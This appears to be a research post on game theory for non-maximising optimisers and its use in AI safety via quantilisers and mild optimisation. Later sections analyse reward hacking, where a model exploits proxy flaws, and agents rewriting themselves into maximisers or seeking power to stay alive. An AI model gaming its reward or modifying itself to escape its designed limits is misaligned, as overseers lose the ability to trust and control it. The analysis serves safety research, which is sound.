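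The sum preserves selectiveness, so replacing a player's optimiser with a less selective one keeps every existing equilibrium and may add new ones. Swapping maximisers for satisficers or quantilisers can therefore make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, but it cannot rule out mutual defection.

### Acceptable choices and acceptable outcomes

Nardo's equilibrium appears in the 2015 paper by Hedges and colleagues as the "selection equilibrium". They compare it with a "quantifier equilibrium", which requires only that the payoff be acceptable to each player. When every player is consequentialist, the two definitions agree. Otherwise, every selection equilibrium is a quantifier equilibrium, but a quantifier equilibrium may not be a selection equilibrium.

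They illustrate the difference with the voting contest in which judge 1 prefers contestant A and the other two judges want to vote for the winner. Of the eight possible profiles, six are quantifier equilibria and four are selection equilibria:

| Votes | Winner | Quantifier equilibrium | Selection equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | A | yes | yes |
| AAB | A | yes | no |
| ABA | A | yes | no |
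| ABB | B | yes | yes |
| BAA | A | yes | yes |
| BAB | B | no | no |
| BBA | B | no | no |
| BBB | B | yes | yes |

In AAB, A wins whatever judge 3 does. Judge 3 would have been content voting for A, so a win for A counts as an acceptable outcome, even though judge 3 voted for B and lost. AAB is not a selection equilibrium, because that definition depends on the vote itself. The selection equilibria match the Nash equilibria of a conventional model with payoffs assigned by hand. If all three judges only want to vote for the winner, all eight profiles are quantifier equilibria, but only the two unanimous ones are selection equilibria.

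### When does an equilibrium exist?

Some mixtures of agents always have an equilibrium. If every player is a satisficer with a single anchor, they are in equilibrium when they all choose their anchors. An equilibrium also exists if one player is instead a maximiser with finitely many options, because that player can choose a best response to the others' anchors. In matching pennies, for example, a satisficer anchored at heads and a maximiser who wants to match are in equilibrium when both show heads, even though the satisficer loses.

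With two or more maximisers, the classical remedy is to let players randomise. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over options. Hedges (2013), in *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals*, extends this to players described by quantifiers. The numbers of players and options must still be finite, and each player's payoffs must belong to a space in which one can take averages. Each quantifier must satisfy three further conditions:

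- In every task it accepts some payoff, and at least one option yields an acceptable payoff.
- The acceptable payoffs form a closed, convex set, so that any average of two acceptable payoffs is also acceptable.
- Acceptability survives limits. If a sequence of tasks converges and an acceptable payoff in each converges too, the limiting payoff is acceptable in the limiting task.

The proof follows one of Nash's. The conditions ensure that every profile has a non-empty, convex set of best responses, and that limits of best responses are best responses to the limiting profile. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees a profile that is a best response to itself.

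Most of the agents in Nardo's catalogue meet these conditions. When payoffs are real numbers, the maximiser, the satisficer, the better-than-average agent, the quantiliser and argmax with slack all accept every payoff above some threshold, and the threshold moves continuously as the payoffs change. Any finite game among them therefore has a mixed equilibrium. The theorem does not cover the rock or the fixed-point optimiser, because no quantifier describes them. Nardo's formalism can express mixed strategies by treating each distribution as an option, but this changes what some agents accept. A satisficer whose anchor pays 2 would reject an option that pays 0 but accept an even mix of 0 and 5, because the mix averages 2.5.

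Hedges gives each player a separate payoff space. Using a single space of lists of n numbers, as Nardo does, and letting player i maximise the i-th number would give the same equilibria, but Hedges explains that the proof would fail because the quantifiers would no longer be continuous. Suppose player 1's two options yield (1, 0) and (1 + δ, 5). Player 1 chooses the first option when δ is slightly negative and the second when it is slightly positive, so the chosen list jumps from about (1, 0) to about (1, 5) even though player 1's own payoff has hardly changed.

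A modeller can avoid this obstacle when payoffs are lists of numbers. Player 1's quantifier can accept every list whose first number equals the best that player 1 can achieve, whether or not any option produces that list. The acceptable set is then closed and convex and changes continuously, so Hedges's conditions hold again, and the equilibria stay the same. The difficulty is greater when payoffs are states of the physical world, the kind Nardo would most like to use. There is no average of a future full of paperclips and a future full of happy humans. A modeller could use lotteries over futures instead, but would then have to specify which lotteries each agent accepts and check that those sets are convex. Hedges's guarantee that an equilibrium exists therefore covers fewer payoff sets than Nardo's definition of equilibrium, which applies to any.

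The more recent *Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2024) examines how often games have an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Each player chooses one of their top k options given what the others do. The paper calls these players satisficers, but in Nardo's terms they are quantilisers with equal base weights. Some games have no such equilibrium even when every player will accept a second-best option. But as the number of players grows, the share of these games shrinks rapidly towards zero, even if only one player will accept a second-best option and the rest maximise. When every player maximises, about 63 per cent of games have such an equilibrium.

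Different relaxations of argmax can predict very different equilibria. Pradelski and Tarbush discuss a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request, plus a bonus of 20 for asking exactly one shekel less than the other player. Maximisers have no equilibrium unless they randomise. Players who accept their top two options have three, (20, 20), (19, 20) and (20, 19), all with high requests. Players who use argmax with slack have none until the slack reaches 8, and their equilibria involve only low requests until it reaches 18. In an experiment by Arad and Rubinstein (2012), people tended to make high requests. This favours the ranking model here, though one game isn't enough to show which model is better in general. Pradelski and Tarbush also construct a game with the same best responses in which the two kinds of player have the same equilibria.

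### Building larger games from smaller ones

The Nash sum combines players who move at the same time. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, defines an approximate version of any optimiser, which permits an option if the original would permit it in some task whose payoffs differ from the true ones by at most ε. When the option sets are finite, approximating each player and then taking the Nash sum gives the same equilibria as taking the Nash sum first and then approximating the whole game, so errors by several players are equivalent to a single small change in the game.

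Ghani, like Hedges, gives each player a separate payoff space, and Ghani's result doesn't carry over to every game with Nardo's single payoff set. Suppose a maximiser and a minimiser share one number as their payoff, and each can misjudge any payoff by up to 1. The current profile pays 0, the maximiser could raise this to 2 by deviating, and the minimiser could lower it to −2. The maximiser may stay put because it may see both 0 and 2 as 1, and the minimiser may stay put because it may see both 0 and −2 as −1. No single altered game explains both choices, since the current profile would have to pay 1 and −1 at once.

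Open games, which Ghani and colleagues introduced in 2016, give a fuller theory of how games combine. An open game is a component that can connect to other components. It receives information about earlier moves and passes on its players' choices, while payoffs travel back from later components to earlier ones. For every possible past and every possible continuation, it specifies which strategies are best responses. Placing single decisions side by side gives simultaneous games with the equilibria described above, and placing them end to end gives games in which players observe earlier moves. In one of Ghani and colleagues' examples, a monopolist sets the price of tyres, and two rival carmakers see the price and then simultaneously decide how much to produce. The Nash sum alone can't express the order of these moves.

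The theory of games played in turns has also advanced since Escardó and Oliva's first paper. *Higher-order games with dependent types* (Escardó and Oliva, 2023) covers games in which earlier moves determine the available options, as in noughts and crosses, where a player can't use an occupied square. Their method computes strategies that are optimal from every position, including those that optimal play never reaches. They checked the proofs in the proof assistant Agda.

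### Choices as evidence

The speculative extension at the end of Part 2 depends on the difference between two theories of choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an option by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what choosing it would be evidence for. The two disagree in the prisoner's dilemma when the players are exact replicas, because neither player's choice affects the other's, but one player's cooperation is conclusive evidence that the other cooperates too.

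Nardo locates the disagreement in the deviation map. Uᵢ holds the other choices fixed, as causal decision theory requires. For replicas, Nardo replaces it with a map that changes every choice together:

Uᵢᴱ(x)(α) = (α, …, α)

Each player's task now assigns 2 to C, because both would cooperate, and 1 to D, because both would defect. Two maximisers choose C, and (C, C) is the only equilibrium. The optimiser is still argmax, so the formalism separates how hard an agent optimises from how it thinks its choice relates to the other players' choices.

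A problem arises when the players use different maps. Nardo considers an evidential satisficer and a causal maximiser who are very unlikely to choose differently, and proposes finding the equilibria and then discarding any profile in which the choices differ. With the satisficer anchored at C, Part 2 reports (C, D) as the unique equilibrium. But a commenter noticed that the filter should remove this profile, leaving no equilibrium.

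This happens because the evidential map can describe a profile the players haven't chosen. At (C, D), it maps the satisficer's current choice, C, to (C, C), so the satisficer credits C with a payoff of 2 while it actually receives 0. This error can't occur with the causal map, because "changing" one's choice to the one already made leaves the profile as it was: Uᵢ(x)(xᵢ) = x. The proof by Hedges and colleagues that every selection equilibrium is also a quantifier equilibrium relies on this identity. Without it the theorem fails, and (C, D) is a counterexample because the satisficer permits C but would not accept a payoff of 0.

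A natural repair is to count a profile as an equilibrium only if every player's map satisfies the identity there. The evidential map satisfies it only when all players choose alike, so the repair has the same effect as Nardo's filter. Two evidential maximisers still cooperate. The evidential satisficer anchored at C and the causal maximiser have no equilibrium. This is the right result, because the satisficer always cooperates in this game and the maximiser always defects, so they can't also be nearly certain to choose alike. If the satisficer's anchor is D, it permits both options, and (D, D) remains an equilibrium.

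The evidential map also assumes perfect correlation. If the other player makes the same choice with probability p, cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields 3 − 2p, so an evidential maximiser cooperates only when p is above 0.75. Nardo's deviation maps return a single profile for each choice, so they can't represent a p of 0.7 or 0.9. Representing those values would require maps that return probability distributions over profiles.

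## What does the framework say about AI agents built to optimise less hard?

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want from an AI system, so they give it a proxy, a measurable score that usually rises and falls with what they want. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation can lead a system to systematically exploit small flaws in its proxy. Mild optimisation is an attempt to limit the damage by building agents that pursue the proxy less hard.

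*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a worked example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. Before any optimisation, it gives a good answer 49 per cent of the time, a fair answer 49 per cent and a "hack" 2 per cent. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A proxy for quality scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because it partly rewards an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the hack. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, but a maximiser always gives the hack, with a quality of 0.4, while the unoptimised model averages 0.743.

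Nardo describes mild optimisation as replacing argmax with a less selective optimiser, which permits every option argmax permits and possibly others. In this example, a satisficer anchored at the good answer permits both the good answer and the hack. So do argmax with a slack of 0.05 and a possibilistic quantiliser with q at 10 per cent. Any of these agents could therefore choose either answer.

### What a less selective optimiser can guarantee

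In a purely possibilistic model, making an optimiser less selective than argmax never adds a guarantee of safety in a task that has a best option. Suppose a designer proves that the less selective optimiser permits no disastrous option in such a task. Argmax permits only some of the same options, so it can't permit a disastrous one either.

Selectivity is also a poor measure of danger. The least selective optimiser permits every option in every task, including the worst. An agent that always rejected the highest-scoring option would avoid the hack, but it isn't mild by Nardo's description, because it excludes what argmax permits.

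Ghani's approximate optimisers at least quantify mildness, using a permitted error ε. A larger ε permits more options, and any option permitted by approximating by ε and then by δ is also permitted by a single approximation by ε + δ. But every approximation of argmax still permits all the options that argmax permits.

### Taylor's bound

Jessica Taylor's original quantiliser, from *Quantilizers* (2016), does come with a guarantee, because it assigns probabilities to options. Its base distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked.

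Let γ(x) be the base probability of option x and p(x) the probability that the quantiliser chooses it. The quantiliser keeps the base probabilities of the options with the highest expected utility until they add up to q, sets the rest to zero, and divides by q so that the total is 1. No option can gain more than a factor of 1/q, so p(x) ≤ γ(x)/q. For any cost c(x) that is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all options gives

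Σ p(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(x)·c(x)

The quantiliser's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of following the base distribution. To bound the probability of a disaster, let the cost be 1 for disastrous options and 0 for the others. If the base distribution has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent has at most a one in ten thousand chance. The designer only needs to know that the base distribution rarely picks disastrous options, not which options those are.

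Taylor also proved that the quantiliser has the highest expected utility among all agents that choose each option with at most 1/q times its base probability, a result that *When to use quantilization* restates. This is because the best strategy under that cap is to give the best option as much probability as the cap allows, then do the same for the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1.

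The three answers show how much depends on q:

| Agent | Probability of the hack | Average true quality | Answers the possibilistic version permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 2% | 0.743 | good, fair, hack |
| Quantiliser, q = 50% | 4% | 0.88 | good, hack |
| Quantiliser, q = 10% | 20% | 0.80 | good, hack |
| Quantiliser, q = 2% | 100% | 0.40 | hack |

The second and third rows have the same set of permitted answers, although the hack is five times as likely in the third. A possibilistic model therefore can't express Taylor's bound. It also permits the highest-scoring option when the base distribution gives that option a probability of zero, although Taylor's quantiliser would never choose it.

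The bound fails if costs can be negative, meaning that some options have side benefits. Suppose an option drawn from the base distribution is equally likely to do 100 units of unintended good or 100 units of harm, so the average cost is 0. A quantiliser with q at 50 per cent that ranks the harmful option higher has an expected cost of 100, whereas the bound would be twice the average cost, which is still 0.

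Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One concern is that the factor 1/q can compound. If a disaster takes three unusual moves in a row, each with a base probability of 1 per cent, an agent sampling from the base distribution causes it once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilises each move separately with q at 1 per cent might cause it every time.

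### Replacing sets with probabilities

Nardo's proposed fix replaces the powerset P in the type (X→R)→P(X) with any commutative monad. A monad here represents uncertainty. It assigns to each set X a set M(X) of possible beliefs about X, with one rule for representing certainty and another for turning beliefs about beliefs into ordinary beliefs. A commutative monad can also combine beliefs about two unrelated matters, and the order doesn't affect the result. If beliefs are probability distributions, certainty is a probability of 1 and the second rule takes a weighted average. With this monad, Taylor's original quantiliser counts as an optimiser.

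*Uncertainty in all its flavours* covers fifteen such ways of representing uncertainty, from a bare best guess to infinitesimal probabilities, and advises researchers to write theories that work for any monad. It does not return to optimisers or their equilibria. One of its examples, which represents a belief as a convex set of probability distributions, such as "heads with a probability between 20 and 30 per cent", would suit mild optimisation well. A modeller could describe an agent by the set of all distributions that satisfy p(x) ≤ γ(x)/q, and Taylor's bound would hold even if nobody knew which of them the agent followed. However, the monad for these convex sets isn't commutative, so it falls outside the class Nardo planned to use.

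If the monad changes, the definition of equilibrium must change too, because it depends on whether a player's option belongs to a set. Hedges (2014), in *Monad Transformers for Backtracking Search*, had a similar problem with games played in turns. His definition of an optimal strategy relied on one set being contained in another, so it made no sense for an arbitrary monad.

*Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2018) starts from a general method for combining players of type (X→R)→T(X), where T is a monad. The method needs a rule that turns an uncertain payoff into a single payoff. The average works when payoffs are numbers and the uncertainty is probabilistic, but there is no obvious rule when payoffs are states of the physical world. The same problem arose when players wanted to randomise.

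Bolt and colleagues study only the version with sets, and their main result is negative. Suppose the first player can stop and get 0, or continue and let a second player choose whether the first player gets 1 or −1. The second player is content with either. Continuing is right if the first player expects 1, and stopping is right if they expect −1. The method summarises the two replies as one payoff. If it uses the larger, it values continuing at 1 and rules out stopping, yet it still returns the play that ends in −1. Bolt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the right plays against every possible second player only if the first player's permitted options never depend on the payoffs. This limits the method's use for mild optimisers, since satisficers and quantilisers are often content with several options.

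Oliva's work on the probabilistic version is about how to beat a fallible opponent, whereas Taylor studies how much harm a fallible agent can do. Oliva (2021), in *The Selection Monad Transformer*, points out that every opening move in noughts and crosses leads to a draw under perfect play, but some openings are better against an opponent who makes mistakes. Oliva (2025), in *Non-deterministic and Stochastic Selection Functions*, describes players who choose a probability distribution over moves, and a quantiliser could be one of these players. The paper lists a program for computing the best play in such games as work in progress.

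### Filtering and constraining

Nardo gives two ways to restrict an optimiser to a set of legal options. Filtering applies the optimiser and then discards any illegal options. Constraining first gives every illegal option a payoff that the agent would never accept if anything else were available, such as −∞ for a maximiser, and then applies the optimiser.

Suppose a maximiser chooses a real number x with payoff cos(x), and only numbers from π/4 to π/2 are legal. The cosine is largest at multiples of 2π, none of which is legal, so filtering returns nothing. Constraining returns π/4, the best legal choice. A second optimiser can also supply the legal set, which Nardo interprets as one agent supervising another.

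A less selective optimiser has a clear advantage when a supervisor filters its choices. If the supervisor rules out the hack in the earlier example, filtering argmax leaves no answer, while filtering the satisficer leaves the good one. The filtered satisficer no longer permits everything argmax permits, so it can be safe where argmax is not. But the supervisor has to recognise the hack, and mild optimisation is most useful against hazards that nobody has recognised. A designer who can recognise the hack could also exclude it from a maximiser's options, and the maximiser would then give the good answer.

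Constraining works less well for mild optimisers. Nardo left it as an exercise to define constraining for agents that have no payoff they always reject, and one commenter showed why this is hard. In the commenter's example, a professor passes every student who scores above the average but refuses to consider Charlie. Alice has 5 and Bob has 4, so their average is 4.5 and only Alice should pass. If the professor enforces the exclusion by giving Charlie 0, the average drops to 3 and Bob passes too.

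Giving Charlie 4 happens to work here, but if Alice had 2 and Bob had 1, it would raise the average to about 2.3, and only Charlie would pass. The professor needs to leave Charlie out of the average. Nardo's definition doesn't allow this, because each optimiser applies to one fixed set of options. A modeller would need a separate optimiser for each set of legal options, and a rule connecting them.

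A penalty that reliably restrains a maximiser can also fail to restrain other mild optimisers. If the legal options carry less than q of the base weight, a quantiliser makes up the rest from illegal ones, however bad their payoffs. If a satisficer's anchor is itself illegal, giving it a payoff of −∞ makes every option acceptable.

### Would a mild optimiser stay mild?

An agent that can rewrite its own code could also become a maximiser. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer would find this attractive. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. A maximiser of the same utility function would achieve at least as much as the satisficer, unless other agents punish it for being a maximiser. If rewriting itself is easier than working out a complicated plan, the satisficer can reach its threshold by becoming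 a maximiser and leaving the planning to its new self.

In a commenter's example, Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, and she is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and average 9 overall, so rewriting herself as a maximiser is the only way to reach her threshold.

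Another commenter replied that Sally could commit to the whole strategy in advance. Armstrong agreed, but noted that she would then behave like a maximiser without any rewriting. Others objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, and that an agent whose utility stops rising at 9 paperclips wouldn't care about a tenth. Armstrong replied that the second agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the remaining disagreement was about words.

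Nardo's framework suggests that a satisficer might become a maximiser, which is weaker than the claim in Armstrong's title that it wants to. If becoming a maximiser is among the best options, every optimiser less selective than argmax permits it. A satisficer has to become one only when no other option is good enough, as in Sally's case.

MIRI argues that a quantiliser can avoid the problem, because maximising is often a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilise. If actions that build a maximiser, or turn the agent into one, are rare under the base distribution, Taylor's bound keeps the quantiliser from taking them often.

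Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise a different worry, which doesn't depend on self-modification. In their example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the utilities of death, cherry and apple are 10, 5 and 0. A maximiser then chooses death. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's makes it choose the cherry, and swapping death's with the apple's makes it choose the apple. Of the six ways to assign these three utilities, four lead to survival and two to death. Staying alive counts as seeking power here because it keeps more outcomes within reach.

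The general theorem is about any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and chooses outcomes with certain probabilities. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and consider all the rearranged versions of one parameter. The theorem has three conditions:

- There are n rearrangements, each of which turns any version that favours A into one that favours B.
- The results are always parameters that the procedure can take.
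- Two different rearrangements never give the same result, even when they start from different versions.

The versions that favour B then outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1. Turner and Tadepalli show that this kind of result holds for an agent that picks outcomes at random, but not for a "stubborn" agent that always makes the same choice, like Nardo's rock. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the argument to any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the outcomes, including a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes that meet a fixed threshold.

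Nardo's satisficer also depends on which option is its anchor, and this can weaken the tendency. Suppose the anchor is death and the agent picks at random among the outcomes it accepts. Of the six assignments, two make death the only acceptable outcome, two make death and survival equally likely, and two make survival more likely, so neither is favoured overall. The anchor has less effect when there are more outcomes. With ten ways to survive, the assignments that favour survival outnumber those that favour death by 9 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 for a maximiser.

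An agent that always picks its anchor also fits Nardo's model of a satisficer, but it has no tendency to survive. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable options, which the possibilistic model does not specify.

Whether Turner's result applies to a quantiliser depends on the base distribution. If the distribution is uniform over outcomes, the quantiliser's choices depend only on utilities and the result applies. If it gives power-seeking outcomes a combined probability of one in a million and q is 1 per cent, no utility function can raise their probability above one in ten thousand. Rearranging the utilities then cannot make the quantiliser favour those outcomes, so the theorem's first condition fails.

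Even where the theorem applies, it counts utility functions without showing which ones designers are likely to choose. Turner also applies it to trained systems only insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on.

### Mild optimisation in language models

Language models already use something close to a quantiliser. In best-of-n sampling, a model generates n responses, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system can return only a response that was sampled, and the probability that a given response is among the n samples is at most n times its base probability. Taylor's bound therefore holds with n in place of 1/q, so the best of 100 samples has the same bound as a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent.

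In the example with three answers, taking the best of 4 samples raises average quality from 0.743 to 0.844. Average quality falls to 0.808 with 10 samples and to 0.466 with 100, because 100 samples include the hack 87 per cent of the time. The proxy score keeps rising as the number of samples grows.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this rise and fall in true reward is inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. It introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that searches for the setting at which to stop. In the paper's experiments, hedging this way reduced reward hacking with little extra computation.

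*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps argmax but subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that is unlike the model's usual output. In Nardo's terms, this changes the task but not the optimiser. In the example, a penalty of just over 0.02 on the hack would make the good answer score highest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends combining such methods with limits on optimisation, since optimising less hard does not fix an unreliable reward.

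It is harder to build a quantiliser that plans and acts over long periods than one that picks among finished responses. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a writer who had proposed risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

None of this work on language models uses Nardo's formalism, and the possibilistic version would help little. All n samples could be the same response, so best-of-n could return anything the model can generate. The possibilistic version therefore assigns best-of-n the same optimiser for a single sample, which involves no optimisation, as for a million.
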